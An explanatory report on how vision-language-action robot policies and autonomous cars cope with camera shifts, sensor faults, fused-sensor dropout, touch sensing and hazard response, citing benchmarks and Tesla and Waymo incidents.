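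Finally, the researchers changed the goal to another object in the same scene, such as the butter instead of the alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm typically carried out the original task, so the models do not even match the name of the object to the picture. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, which introduces a separate benchmark called LIBERO-Gen, describes the same two faults in high-scoring models, which respond too little to changes in meaning and far too much to trivial changes in the scene.

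### Changes in combination

In a real room, several things change at once. Fei and colleagues tested whether two changes together harm OpenVLA-OFT's performance more than their separate effects would predict. They tested six kinds of change, first one at a time and then in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 attempts for each.

A new background has a small effect on OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on its own, but a considerably larger one when the camera has also moved. The model succeeds in about 97.1% of attempts without any change, in 85.75% with a new background and in 57.3% with a moved camera. If the two changes acted independently, each would preserve the same share of successes whether or not the other was present. The success rate with both changes would then be 85.75 × 57.3 / 97.1 = 51%, but the measured rate was 37.7%.

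Formally, the researchers define a "compositionality gap" as the covariance between the two changes among successful attempts. Let *s*₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, *s*₁₀ and *s*₀₁ the rates with one of them, and *s*₁₁ the rate with both. The gap then works out as

(*s*₁₁*s*₀₀ − *s*₁₀*s*₀₁) / (*s*₀₀ + *s*₁₀ + *s*₀₁ + *s*₁₁)²

The measure is zero if the losses multiply, as in the example, and negative if the two changes together do more harm than that. Multiplying the losses makes more sense here than adding them. Moving the camera lowered the success rate by 40 points and using a new starting pose lowered it by 58, so adding the losses would predict a success rate below zero, but the model still succeeded in 19% of attempts with both changes.

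The gap was negative for all 15 pairs and statistically significant for 12 of them. Tests that vary one thing at a time will therefore overestimate how well this model copes with an ordinary room. The experiment covered only one model, so it is still unknown whether newer ones have the same problem.

### Errors in the movement itself

A robot's motors can be worn or its calibration off even when its surroundings are familiar. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, tested 17 disturbances in four groups: six to the images, five to the robot's actions, three to its surroundings and three to the instruction. Disturbances to the actions reduced success the most. The model π0 succeeded in 52.4% of attempts when the noise in its movements was 2.5% of the largest allowed value, and in none when it was 5%. Its average success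 rate was 44% across the five action disturbances, compared with 63% for images and 81% for instructions.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors, which a wrong movement can cause directly. The ranking depends on how one compares the groups, since a 5% error in a motor command isn't obviously equal to a 5% error in a pixel's brightness. But Cui and colleagues found a similar contrast when they applied the same disturbance in two places. Adding noise to the hand position reported to the policy didn't change success, presumably because the policy could locate the arm in the images. When they added 2 centimetres of noise to the position used by the motor controller, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 96% to 47%.

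Training on varied images doesn't correct calibration errors. Cui and colleagues found that extra training on the LIBERO-Plus changes helped OpenVLA-OFT when the fixed camera moved (79% against 59% without it) but not when a calibration error rotated all its movements (66% against 67%). X-VLA, which outputs a target position for the hand instead of a step from the current one, kept 97% under the same calibration error. A fixed target probably lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error, while errors in successive steps can add up.

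### Average and worst cases

The results so far are averages over many settings, but *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) searched for the worst one. Its program varied the orientation of an object, the position, spread and brightness of a lamp, or the position on the table of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode. In each of 50 rounds, the program tried ten settings, then moved towards those that disturbed the robot's movements most or made the task fail.

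π0.5 normally failed in 4% of attempts. With objects turned at random it failed in 35%, and with the worst orientations that the search found, in 86%. A picture on the table raised failures to 12% in random places and to 46% in the worst ones. Light made less difference to π0.5 (5% and 12%) than to OpenVLA, which failed in 38% of attempts under random lighting and 63% under the worst.

The worst settings are quite specific, so a random test would often miss them. When the researchers spread their samples ten times as widely around the worst orientations, π0.5's failures on the Spatial suite fell from 98% to 18%. An attacker could use the same search to choose where to put a lamp, but a cup can also end up at a bad angle by accident, and the robot may then keep failing until someone moves the cup. Some of the extra failures come from harder tasks rather than worse perception, since a cup lying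 on its side needs a different grasp.

### How cheap is a repair?

A steep drop in success doesn't necessarily mean that a policy needs expensive retraining. The visual encoder is the part of a VLA that turns patches of an image into lists of numbers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, argue that a new viewpoint mainly distorts these numbers while the rest of the network still works. To test this, they froze π0.5 and trained only a small correction to the encoder's output. For each of the 2,048 numbers that describe a patch, the correction learns one factor and one offset:

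new value = (1 + *γ*) × old value + *β*

The factors and offsets are the same for every patch and every image, so there are only 4,096 of them to learn. Learning them raised the success rate at new viewpoints from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger correction inside the encoder, with 4.7 million parameters, reached 90.8%, and fine-tuning across the whole network, with 467 million parameters, reached 90.3%.

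The result is good evidence that the encoder's output still contained what the rest of the network needed, but weaker evidence that the encoder caused the problem, because a correction there can also compensate for later parts of the network that adapt poorly. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) instead places the problem at the end of the network, where it outputs actions. If a VLA expresses its movements in fixed coordinates, the same reach for a cup is represented by different numbers when the arm starts elsewhere. Letting the coordinates depend on what the robot senses helped most with moved cameras and new starting poses, the two changes that reduced performance most in LIBERO-Plus.

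*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* also offers a proof that a simple correction can restore the original behaviour, but the proof doesn't explain the results, so the case for the method rests on the experiments. In the proof, a correction succeeds if the corrected numbers come close to a single average taken over all the old images. A correction that always output this average would satisfy the theorem perfectly, but the robot would get no information from its camera.

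The correction also needs one human demonstration of each task from the new camera position. A company can easily record these when it installs a robot or deliberately moves a camera, but the correction doesn't help in the hours after someone has knocked the camera without noticing.

Guo and colleagues instead prepare the policy in advance, with a training method called RobustVLA. It adds the movement errors that increase the training loss most, and it trains the network to output the same movement when only the image or the wording has changed. An algorithm repeatedly selects the image or wording disturbance that currently reduces performance most. Average success across all 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% for π0 to 76.6% with RobustVLA, while success in undisturbed conditions fell only from 96.0% to 95.5%. The gains were very uneven. Success rose from 21% to 94% with dead pixels in the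 image, but only from 31% to 36% with random noise in the movements.

Such training generally helps mainly with the changes it covers. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with a moved camera, but only from 22% to 30% with a new starting pose, which the extra demonstrations did not vary. Liu and colleagues trained π0.5 on the bad settings their search had found, but it still failed 57% of the time in the worst object orientations, down from 86%. A high score after such training may be a poor guide to performance under changes that were left out. In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing benchmarks can mislead because they capture complex distribution shifts poorly, and they propose rethinking the training data along with the tests.

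### Newer models

Models from 2026 do much better on LIBERO-Plus overall, but moving the camera still causes problems. The next table gives success rates in percent on the final version of the benchmark, which has 10,030 altered tasks. Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most of their models could solve, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample of altered tasks would be.

| Model | Overall | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Background |
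|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| Leap-VLA | 69.2 | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| ABot-M0 | 80.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| ΔWAM | 87.8 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 94.1 |

The figures for ABot-M0 come from *RoboSeed* (2026), which found that the model completed 96.75% of the standard tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a world-action model, which also learns to predict how the scene will change. This model has nearly overcome the problem with starting poses, but it still fails in about four out of ten attempts when the camera is moved. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six current models and found average success rates of 58% with a moved camera and 60% with changes to the robot.

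*Leap-VLA* (2026) is an exception to this order. Its model copes fairly well with a moved camera but badly with new lighting, which the paper attributes to overfitting to the colours and brightness of the training images. Anyone deploying a robot therefore has to test the particular model and can't assume that new lighting is harmless.

Training on varied data can largely fix the problem of a moved camera in simulation. With a moved camera, the model in *ZimaBlue* (2026) improved from 58% to 95% after training on the benchmark's own training set. Rearranged objects may be a harder problem to fix. *StellaVLA* (2026) gives the model a structured demonstration of the task while it works. This added 23.5 points with a moved camera but only 0.1 with rearranged objects, because the objects were no longer where the demonstration showed them.

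### Real arms

Tests on physical robots are fewer and much smaller, but their results are mostly similar. *LIBERO-VPro* includes 200 attempts on a real Franka arm, ten for each combination of model, task and condition. π0.5 completed every undisturbed attempt at both tasks. With another object in the target's usual place, it succeeded once in ten attempts at one task and never at the other, while the second model, LaWAM, never succeeded at either. The shortcut therefore appears on a physical robot as well as in simulation.

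The size of an effect carries over less well from simulation to reality, or from one task to another. Without the fixed camera's view, π0.5 succeeded in 43% of simulated attempts but only one of 20 real ones. Delaying that camera's images by one planning cycle cut the model's success at picking up and placing an object from ten out of ten to two, but did no harm in a simpler task of moving a box.

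The best evidence that a repair works on a real arm comes from Guo and colleagues. They trained policies on 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks, and every method succeeded in all undisturbed attempts. Under disturbance, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's. More demonstrations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When picking up a bowl, π0 succeeded in 37.5%, 60% and 65% of attempts with 25, 50 and 100 demonstrations, while RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5%, 92.5% and 95%. The researchers physically changed the lighting, added objects, disturbed the motor calibration and used real speech, but they added the image noise digitally. They left out external pushes, which could have damaged the robot.

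There is less evidence for encoder corrections on real arms. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* describes "consistent success" on five tasks after one demonstration from a new viewpoint, but gives no success rates. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) shows a real arm working while a person moves the camera by hand. The remaining failures came mainly from objects at the edge of the picture, the arm blocking the camera's view and movements beyond the arm's reach. Correcting the encoder can't fix the first two when the camera doesn't show the object.

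Simulated scores are a poor guide to how often a robot will succeed in the real world. On 11 tasks from RoboChallenge, a public test on physical robots, *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports success rates of 33.6% for its own model and 12.7% for π0.5, which completes about 97% of the standard simulated LIBERO tasks. The tasks differ, so perception may account for only part of the gap. Simulation is more useful for finding which changes a policy can't handle than for predicting how often it will fail on a factory floor.

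The success rates also don't measure how dangerous the failures were. When Liu and colleagues altered the scene around a physical arm, it made jerky, oscillating movements, which they consider a serious risk to people nearby. In one of the simulated failures that Fei and colleagues describe, an arm didn't turn far enough and hit another object.

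## Do more sensors make a robot safer?

An extra sensor helps most if it fails at different times from the others and the software can still work after losing one of them. A wrist camera kept some robot control policies working after researchers moved the fixed camera. Most automated cars carry cameras, lidar and radar for a similar reason, and makers of humanoid robots are adding radar and touch-sensitive skin.

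### What blinds each sensor

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews faults in the cameras, lidars and radars on automated cars. The table adds the usual weak points of the sensors on robot arms and humanoids.

| Sensor | Measures well | What blinds or misleads it | What wears or drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, texture, what kind of thing an object is | Glare, darkness, fog, drops or dirt on the lens | Pixels die, the lens cracks, the mount shifts |
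| Depth camera | Shape at close range | Sunlight, glass, shiny or very dark surfaces | Its parts move out of alignment |
| Lidar | Distance and shape, by day or night | Fog, rain, snow, glass, dark surfaces, wet roads | The laser weakens, the scanner wears |
| Radar | Distance and speed of approach, in most weather | Reflections that create ghost objects, other radars | The amplifier weakens, the beam direction shifts |
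| Force sensor | Total push at a wrist or joint | Fast movement or a heavy tool, which can resemble a push | The reading at rest drifts with temperature |
| Tactile skin | Where contact occurs, and how hard | Anything that isn't touching it | The surface wears, the reading at rest shifts |
| Proprioception | Joint positions and speeds | Loose gears, an arm that bends under load | The zero position shifts |

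Different types of sensors can share a weakness. Lidar and most depth cameras send out light and measure what comes back, so both can miss a glass door. Fog scatters light, so it degrades both cameras and lidar, but it affects radar much less.

Possenti and colleagues consider slow drift particularly insidious because the system keeps running while its sensors' readings gradually diverge. Faults can also combine. For example, a small crack in a lens may let in moisture, which condenses and scatters light in changing patterns. The researchers derived these combinations from the individual faults rather than from recorded failures, so it is unclear how common they are.

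Extra sensors can interfere with existing ones. A lidar's laser can permanently damage a camera's pixels, and lidars can pick up each other's pulses. In Tempe, Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a car has two sensors that each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, and it brakes if either one reports an obstacle. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle 1 time in a million (0.001 × 0.001). *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) uses this reasoning to argue for two separate sensing systems, since "both would have to fail at exactly the same time".

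A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent sensors at once. Suppose two sensors each miss 1,000 obstacles in a million, and such events cause 5% of each sensor's misses. Both sensors then miss the same 50 obstacles for a shared reason. Each also misses 950 for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide in 0.00095² of cases, or about 0.9 in a million. In total, both sensors miss about 51 obstacles in a million, about fifty times as many as if their misses were fully independent.

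A third sensor would hardly help if the same events disabled it too, because the 50 shared misses would remain. Reducing the shared portion from 5% to 0.5% would cut total misses to about 6.

Two sensors can lose most of the benefit of redundancy if both are worse in the same conditions, even if they don't fail at the same instant for the same reason. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 in 10,000 obstacles in clear weather and 9% in fog, and fog accounts for 1% of driving. Each misses about 1 in 1,000 on average. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss the same obstacle about 81 times in a million (0.01 × 0.09²), almost always in fog. Replacing the lidar with a radar that misses 1 in 1,000 in any weather reduces this to about 1 in a million.

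*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, allows for some dependence. It treats two errors as approximately independent if the rate at which they occur together is at most *c* times the product of their separate rates, where *c* is a modest number. In the examples above, *c* would have to be 51 or 81. Mobileye argues that cameras and lidar may still be approximately independent in fog, because a camera tends to miss objects while a lidar tends to mistake particles in the air for objects.

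This is only partly convincing. Possenti and colleagues write that fog, rain and snow also reduce a lidar's range and the number of points it returns, and both effects can cause misses. The software is another possible shared cause. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that the errors of neural networks processing the same sensor's data were too closely correlated for redundancy to help as much as expected. It warns against assuming that errors are independent, even between different sensors.

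A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle also brakes for either sensor's false alarms. If each sensor raises a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 checks, and 5% of these have a cause that affects both sensors, the car brakes needlessly in 1,949 of a million checks, nearly twice as often as with one sensor. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats unnecessary hard braking as a hazard that needs its own safety requirement. Requiring both sensors to agree would cut false alarms to 51 in a million but raise misses to 1,949.

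With three such sensors, the car could brake whenever at least two detect an obstacle. Misses and false alarms would then both fall to about 53 in a million, most of them from shared causes. A car could also slow gently when one sensor detects an obstacle and brake hard only when a second confirms it. But both approaches work only for things that several sensors can measure, and radar, for example, can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

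### Early and late fusion

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate or decision. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software merges their lists of objects. In early fusion, one network receives data from all the sensors before it identifies any objects. Many designs combine partly processed data, an approach engineers sometimes call middle fusion.

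Combining data early can preserve weak evidence. Suppose a person is at a given spot in 1 of 100 cases, and either the camera or the lidar reading alone would raise that chance to 40%. With a threshold of 50%, separate detectors would both discard the detection. But each reading multiplies the odds by 66, from 1:99 to 2:3. If the readings are independent, together they raise the odds to 44:1, a 98% chance that someone is there. Late fusion can use this evidence too, but only if the detectors pass on low scores.

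BEVFusion, a research design that many later papers use for comparison, combines camera and lidar data on a map seen from above. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*. For each part of an image, a network estimates the probability of several possible distances and spreads the visual information along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. The system then adds up each sensor's information in vertical columns to make one flat map per sensor, and stacks the two maps. Another network looks for objects in the stack.

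This gives up some independence, because one network now processes both sensors' data. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* argues that the sensors here may have overlapping views but are not independent. It discusses building one system that can drive safely with radar and lidar alone, and another that can do so without them. Each would have to be good enough by itself, which is harder than building a single good system.

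Fusion also requires knowing exactly where each sensor points and when it took each reading. If a knock turns the camera one degree, an object 50 metres away shifts by almost 90 centimetres relative to the lidar, which is more than the width of a person. If a robot is moving at 18 metres per second and its camera images arrive a tenth of a second late, a parked car ahead appears 1.8 metres out of place unless the software corrects for the delay. Possenti and colleagues point out that each sensor can still appear to work normally in such cases, and that giving one sensor more weight doesn't correct the offset.

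In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) tested BEVFusion with misaligned sensors. They used a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both how many objects a network finds and how accurately it describes them.

| Condition | BEVFusion's score |
|---|---|
| Both sensors intact | 0.70 |
| Sensors out of place, mild to severe | 0.58 to 0.42 |
| Sensors out of step in time, mild to severe | 0.63 to 0.47 |
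| No cameras at all | 0.54 |

Severe misalignment was therefore worse than having no cameras. If the cameras are the sensors that moved, the car would perform better without their data. Essl and colleagues also tried five other fusion methods, and none scored above 0.45 under the worst spatial misalignment.

Even well-aligned sensors can disagree. A camera may detect a person on a poster where the lidar detects only a flat wall, or the lidar may miss someone in a dark coat whom the camera detects easily. A robot that always trusted the same sensor would be wrong in one of these cases. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares camera and lidar detectors object by object and relates their disagreements to the objects' attributes. Such comparisons could help a robot decide which sensor to trust for each object, rather than for a whole scene.

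### When a sensor drops out

A network that always receives data from both sensors in training may never learn to work with only one. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that the fusion models of the time detected nothing when all lidar points were missing, even though their cameras still worked.

Essl and colleagues repeated this kind of test with newer designs. The table shows mean average precision in percent, a standard measure that rises as a system finds more of the real objects and falls as it makes more false detections.

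| Network | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

In tests by Kumar and colleagues, a version of BEVFusion that used only cameras reached 35.6%, and one that used only lidar reached 64.7%. The cameras' weakness at the task therefore doesn't fully explain the collapse to 1.1%. The two papers' set-ups differ, so small differences between their results mean little, but the images clearly contained useful information that the fused network hadn't learned to use by itself.

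Training can fix much of this. Essl and colleagues trained SB-BEVFusion on each example with both sensors, with lidar only and with cameras only. They also averaged the two maps instead of stacking them. They retrained only the later part of the network, with three passes through the expanded data. The result was slightly more precise than BEVFusion even with both sensors working. *MambaFusion* (2026) similarly hid sensors with a probability of 15% during training. Its network kept 85% of its mean average precision without cameras and 67% without lidar.

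Losing part of a sensor's data does less damage. Without retraining the network, Kumar and colleagues blurred patches of the camera images to imitate a dirty or fogged lens, and randomly removed lidar points to imitate bad weather. With both sensors in use, precision fell from 68.5% to 65.7% when they obscured the cameras and to 50.1% when they removed many of the lidar points. The same loss of lidar data reduced the lidar-only network's precision to 34.1%, so the cameras recovered about 16 percentage points.

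These results are good evidence that a second sensor helps when only one is degraded. But Kumar and colleagues degraded each sensor separately, while real fog would affect both. Fog also removes distant lidar returns before near ones, which removing returns at random doesn't reproduce. In fog, a car might still detect the van beside it but miss a pedestrian at the distance where it needs to start braking.

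Robot arms can depend on one type of sensor just as heavily. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, trained a two-armed robot on six tasks, including closing a zip and folding a towel. Its policy received an instruction, images from three cameras and the electric currents in its motors, which give some indication of contact. After ordinary training, it succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts. When the researchers hid all the images at random for one in ten of the action chunks it generated, it succeeded only twice.

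To address this, Shikada and colleagues trained the network while repeatedly hiding whichever input it relied on most, as estimated from its attention weights. They also rewarded it for spreading its attention more evenly. The resulting policy succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts both with and without the interruptions. A policy trained with inputs hidden at random, and without that reward, succeeded in only 4 of 30 attempts even when all the cameras worked.

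With only five attempts per task, the equal totals don't prove that the interruptions were harmless. The new policy also never closed the zip with all cameras working, while the ordinary one closed it in three of five attempts. The researchers also saw the robot's hands jump abruptly during the interruptions, which is more worrying for anyone nearby. When a chunk generated without images arrived, the command changed about 3.1 times as much as when a normal chunk arrived. The new training reduced this ratio only to 2.3.

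*Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that even robot policies designed for robustness recover little performance after complete camera failure. For a robot near people, completing the task without cameras may be the wrong goal. A controlled stop would usually be safer than continuing with a policy that succeeds half the time and can't see who is in the way.

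### Touch

Cameras are poor at measuring the contact between a gripper and the object it holds, because the fingers block the view and force is mostly invisible. According to *TacVLA* (2026), tactile sensors can measure properties of this contact, including pressure, sideways force, shape and the first signs of slip.

Suppose a gripper holds a cup weighing 3 newtons between two fingers, so friction at each finger must support 1.5 newtons. Friction can support at most *μN*, where *N* is how hard the finger presses and *μ* depends on the surfaces. For a dry cup with *μ* = 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3 newtons. If the cup is wet and *μ* falls to 0.25, each finger must press with at least 6 newtons. The wet cup may look almost the same on camera, but the edge of the contact area usually starts to slide before the rest. A sensor that detects this early sliding gives the robot a chance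 to tighten its grip before it drops the cup.

The best controlled test of touch comes from Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*. They fitted a real arm with two cheap pads, each producing a 32-by-16 pressure map that the policy processes like a small black-and-white picture. On three tasks, they trained policies with and without touch, and with and without a wrist camera, from the same demonstrations. All the policies kept their other cameras. The table shows successes out of 60 attempts.

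| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 13 | 30 | 49 | 43 |
| Plugging in a plug | 9 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 13 | 28 | 43 | 39 |

Touch helped more than the wrist camera in all three tasks, though the difference on the plug task was too small to be statistically reliable. Adding the camera to touch did not reliably help, and policies with both did slightly worse on two tasks, perhaps by chance or because of how they had learned to use the extra images. Touch made no difference when the robot only had to place a rigid block in plain view (15 successes in 25 with or without it). Yang and colleagues used one type of robot, one type of pad and one training run per policy, so the exact gains may not carry over to other setups.

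How a policy uses touch seems to matter as much as having it. In *VT-WAM* (2026), a VLA that took touch as another input succeeded in 33% of attempts at three tasks involving contact with a surface, no better than the vision-only π0.5 with 37%. On the same tasks, a world-action model that also learned to predict how the tactile sensor would deform succeeded in 82%. *TacPAC* (2026) tested a similar model with parts removed. The full model succeeded in 64% of attempts at five tasks. This fell to 33% when the model could correct its movements by touch but not predict touch, and to 22% without touch. A policy that can predict what contact should feel like may be better at recognising when something has gone wrong.

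Other recent papers report high success rates, such as 95% on four tasks for *ForeTac-VLA* (2026) and 77.5% on six for *SimpleTouch* (2026), but the tasks differ too much to rank the results. *SimpleTouch* also found that policies with weaker use of touch still misread contact and slip, or made corrections that didn't work.

Nearly all these figures measure reliability rather than safety. A robot can wipe a whiteboard successfully while pressing far too hard. In *TacPAC*, the earlier model T-Rex had a slightly higher average success rate than another model, Dream-Tac (48% against 45%), but Dream-Tac did better on the two tasks where damaging the object counted as failure, one of which was moving a potato chip. Ranking the two by average success would therefore have put the rougher one first. Yang and colleagues tested gentleness by having a robot place a sponge without deforming it. The robot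 succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts with touch and 19 of 25 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

The main limit of touch sensing for protecting people is that most robot skin responds only after contact. Suppose an arm moving at half a metre per second takes 20 milliseconds to react to contact, then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. It travels another 6 centimetres after touching someone, enough to crush a finger against a table. To stop within 5 millimetres, it could move at only about 12 centimetres per second. Softer padding would allow more speed, but touch can't replace sensing at a distance for a fast or heavy machine.

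Some skins therefore also sense people before contact. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes Gene.01, an Italian humanoid whose skin detects force, pressure, contact, temperature and proximity. According to Lrytas' *Pristatytas robotas su „oda“, galinčia užkirsti kelią nelaimei* (2026), the company says this lets the robot slow down or change its movement before it touches someone. The first tests in a working shipyard are planned for early 2027, so there is no field evidence yet. Stockhausen's *Der tote Winkel der Humanoiden* (2026) reports that the German company Waveye is trying to solve the same problem with a radar on a humanoid's chest.

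Skin also wears faster than a camera behind a window, because a fingertip rubs against everything the robot handles. Yang and colleagues found that replacing a pad could change its baseline reading. A policy trained with the old pad might treat a slightly higher reading at rest as a light touch, and the robot could close its gripper too early or too weakly. A pad on the inside of a finger also can't detect the robot's elbow hitting a person.

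### The dispute over camera-only driving

In May 2021, Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar. *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (Claims Journal, 2021) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called radar one of the last "crutches" he wanted to remove on the way to full autonomy. He had also long opposed lidar. The Model S and Model X followed in February 2022, according to *Tesla Launches Camera-Based Autopilot for Model S/X, as Radar Dropped* (Tesla North, 2022).

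*Tesla Vision comes to North America* (Spencer, 2021) reported Tesla's claim that the switch to cameras allowed it to analyse large volumes of real-world data. Musk said the eight-camera system worked better than the best human drivers (Fortune, 2021). But Tesla temporarily limited automatic steering to 75 miles per hour in the new cars without radar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US group that rates cars, withdrew its top safety award from these cars until it could test them. The withdrawal was a precaution and doesn't show that the cars were worse.

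In the earlier example, adding a second sensor cut misses from 1,000 to 51 in a million, even though the two sensors shared some causes of failure. To match that alone, the camera would have to cut its misses about twentyfold. Training on more data can improve a camera system and might achieve this for misses caused by unusual clothing or poses, but it can't recover a pedestrian whom glare has erased from the image. Using eight cameras doesn't solve the problem either, because they mostly point in different directions and fog affects all of them.

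The arithmetic does support one of Tesla's arguments, that a poor second sensor adds false alarms. Radar reflects strongly off metal objects that don't matter, such as a bridge or a plate in the road. Designers can tune the radar to ignore most of these, but it will then miss more real obstacles. If it detects only half of them, but its misses are independent of the camera's, it still halves the number of missed obstacles, from 1,000 to 500 in a million. But if the radar ignores stationary objects and the camera's worst misses are stopped lorries, the radar may add almost nothing. Removing radar didn't end Tesla's false alarms, since some of the data on unexpected braking coincided with the switch to cameras alone.

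Waymo's robotaxis use cameras, lidar and radar together. The main argument for combining sensors, given in Mobileye's 2017 paper, is that radar works well in weather that obscures a camera's view, while a camera is unlikely to be affected by the metal objects that cause radar errors. This argument is persuasive because it shows that the sensors tend to fail for different reasons. But multiplying their miss rates to estimate how often they will all miss the same object gives too low a figure when they share a weakness, a power supply or software.

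Cameras are often said to be enough for a car because people drive with their eyes. People have to slow down in fog, and a camera-only car could do the same. If it can see 30 metres ahead, responds in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop within that distance from about 60 kilometres per hour. A car with fewer sensors need not be more dangerous if it drives more slowly or stays off the road in bad conditions, but it has to detect when its view has worsened. US regulators have investigated whether Tesla's system does this well enough.

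Having several types of sensor also doesn't guarantee that a car will avoid someone it has detected. Uber's car in Tempe had all three types and detected the woman in good time, but the sensors all fed the same tracking software, which kept discarding her earlier positions.

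## Does a robot that detects a danger respond to it as one?

The Uber car in Tempe detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, early enough to stop. After detecting something, a robot still has to recognise that it is dangerous in the current situation and then choose a safe action, and either step can fail even when detection works.

Suppose a household robot is clearing a table, and its camera detects a full glass of water on the table and a power strip on the floor. Neither is much of a danger by itself. To recognise the hazard, the robot has to connect the two and infer that it shouldn't carry the glass over the strip. Even then, it might respond badly, for example by putting the glass on the edge of the table, right above the strip.

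Because each step depends on the one before, the success rates multiply. If a robot detects 99% of hazards, recognises 90% of those as dangerous and responds safely to 95% of the ones it recognises, it handles about 85% of hazards safely (0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95). Perfect detection would add less than one percentage point, while perfect recognition would raise the figure to 94%. This calculation leaves out lucky cases, such as a robot that avoids a dangerous object only because it avoids every object.

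### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going. The storm swept it away, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

Waymo reported in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, which was Waymo's whole US fleet according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

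The car therefore detected the water but failed to respond properly. It is harder to tell whether the software recognized the danger, because Waymo left the cause blank in the filing. The software may have underestimated the danger, or estimated it correctly but had no rule that made the car stop. Cameras and lidar provide little information about the depth of muddy water, so the software probably had only a rough estimate.

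Slowing down was a reasonable first step, as it is for many uncertain detections, but a low speed does little to protect a car in deep water. At any speed, a two-ton car with an underside of about 8 square metres starts to float when the water rises roughly 25 centimetres above it, because the car then displaces two tons of water. The car should have slowed, used the extra time to collect better evidence, and stopped at the water's edge if the depth was still unclear.

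As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating conditions (the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which a system is approved) on the day of the incident. It used weather-related controls and altered maps to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. This did not change how the cars respond to water. A company can impose such a limit within hours, and the limit works even if the car can't tell a puddle from a river. New driving software takes longer, partly because engineers have to check that the car won't stop for every puddle.

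The weakness of this remedy is that someone has to predict the flood. In Atlanta a month later, the streets flooded before any flash flood advisory went out, as Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution for AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Rachael Knudsen, who works for the newspaper, was riding in a Waymo that got stuck three times:

- It tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out.
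- It drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stood there for five to ten minutes.
- Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through.

If the car did enter the second flood at normal speed, its software either failed to detect the water or did not treat it as a hazard, which is a different fault from the one in San Antonio. The account comes from one passenger, and Waymo said that only one car in the city needed recovery. The company did not answer a question about floods that a weather alert wouldn't predict, such as one caused by a burst water main.

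Waymo then halted its service in five cities. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith called a pause the responsible choice in the short term, but said that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather".

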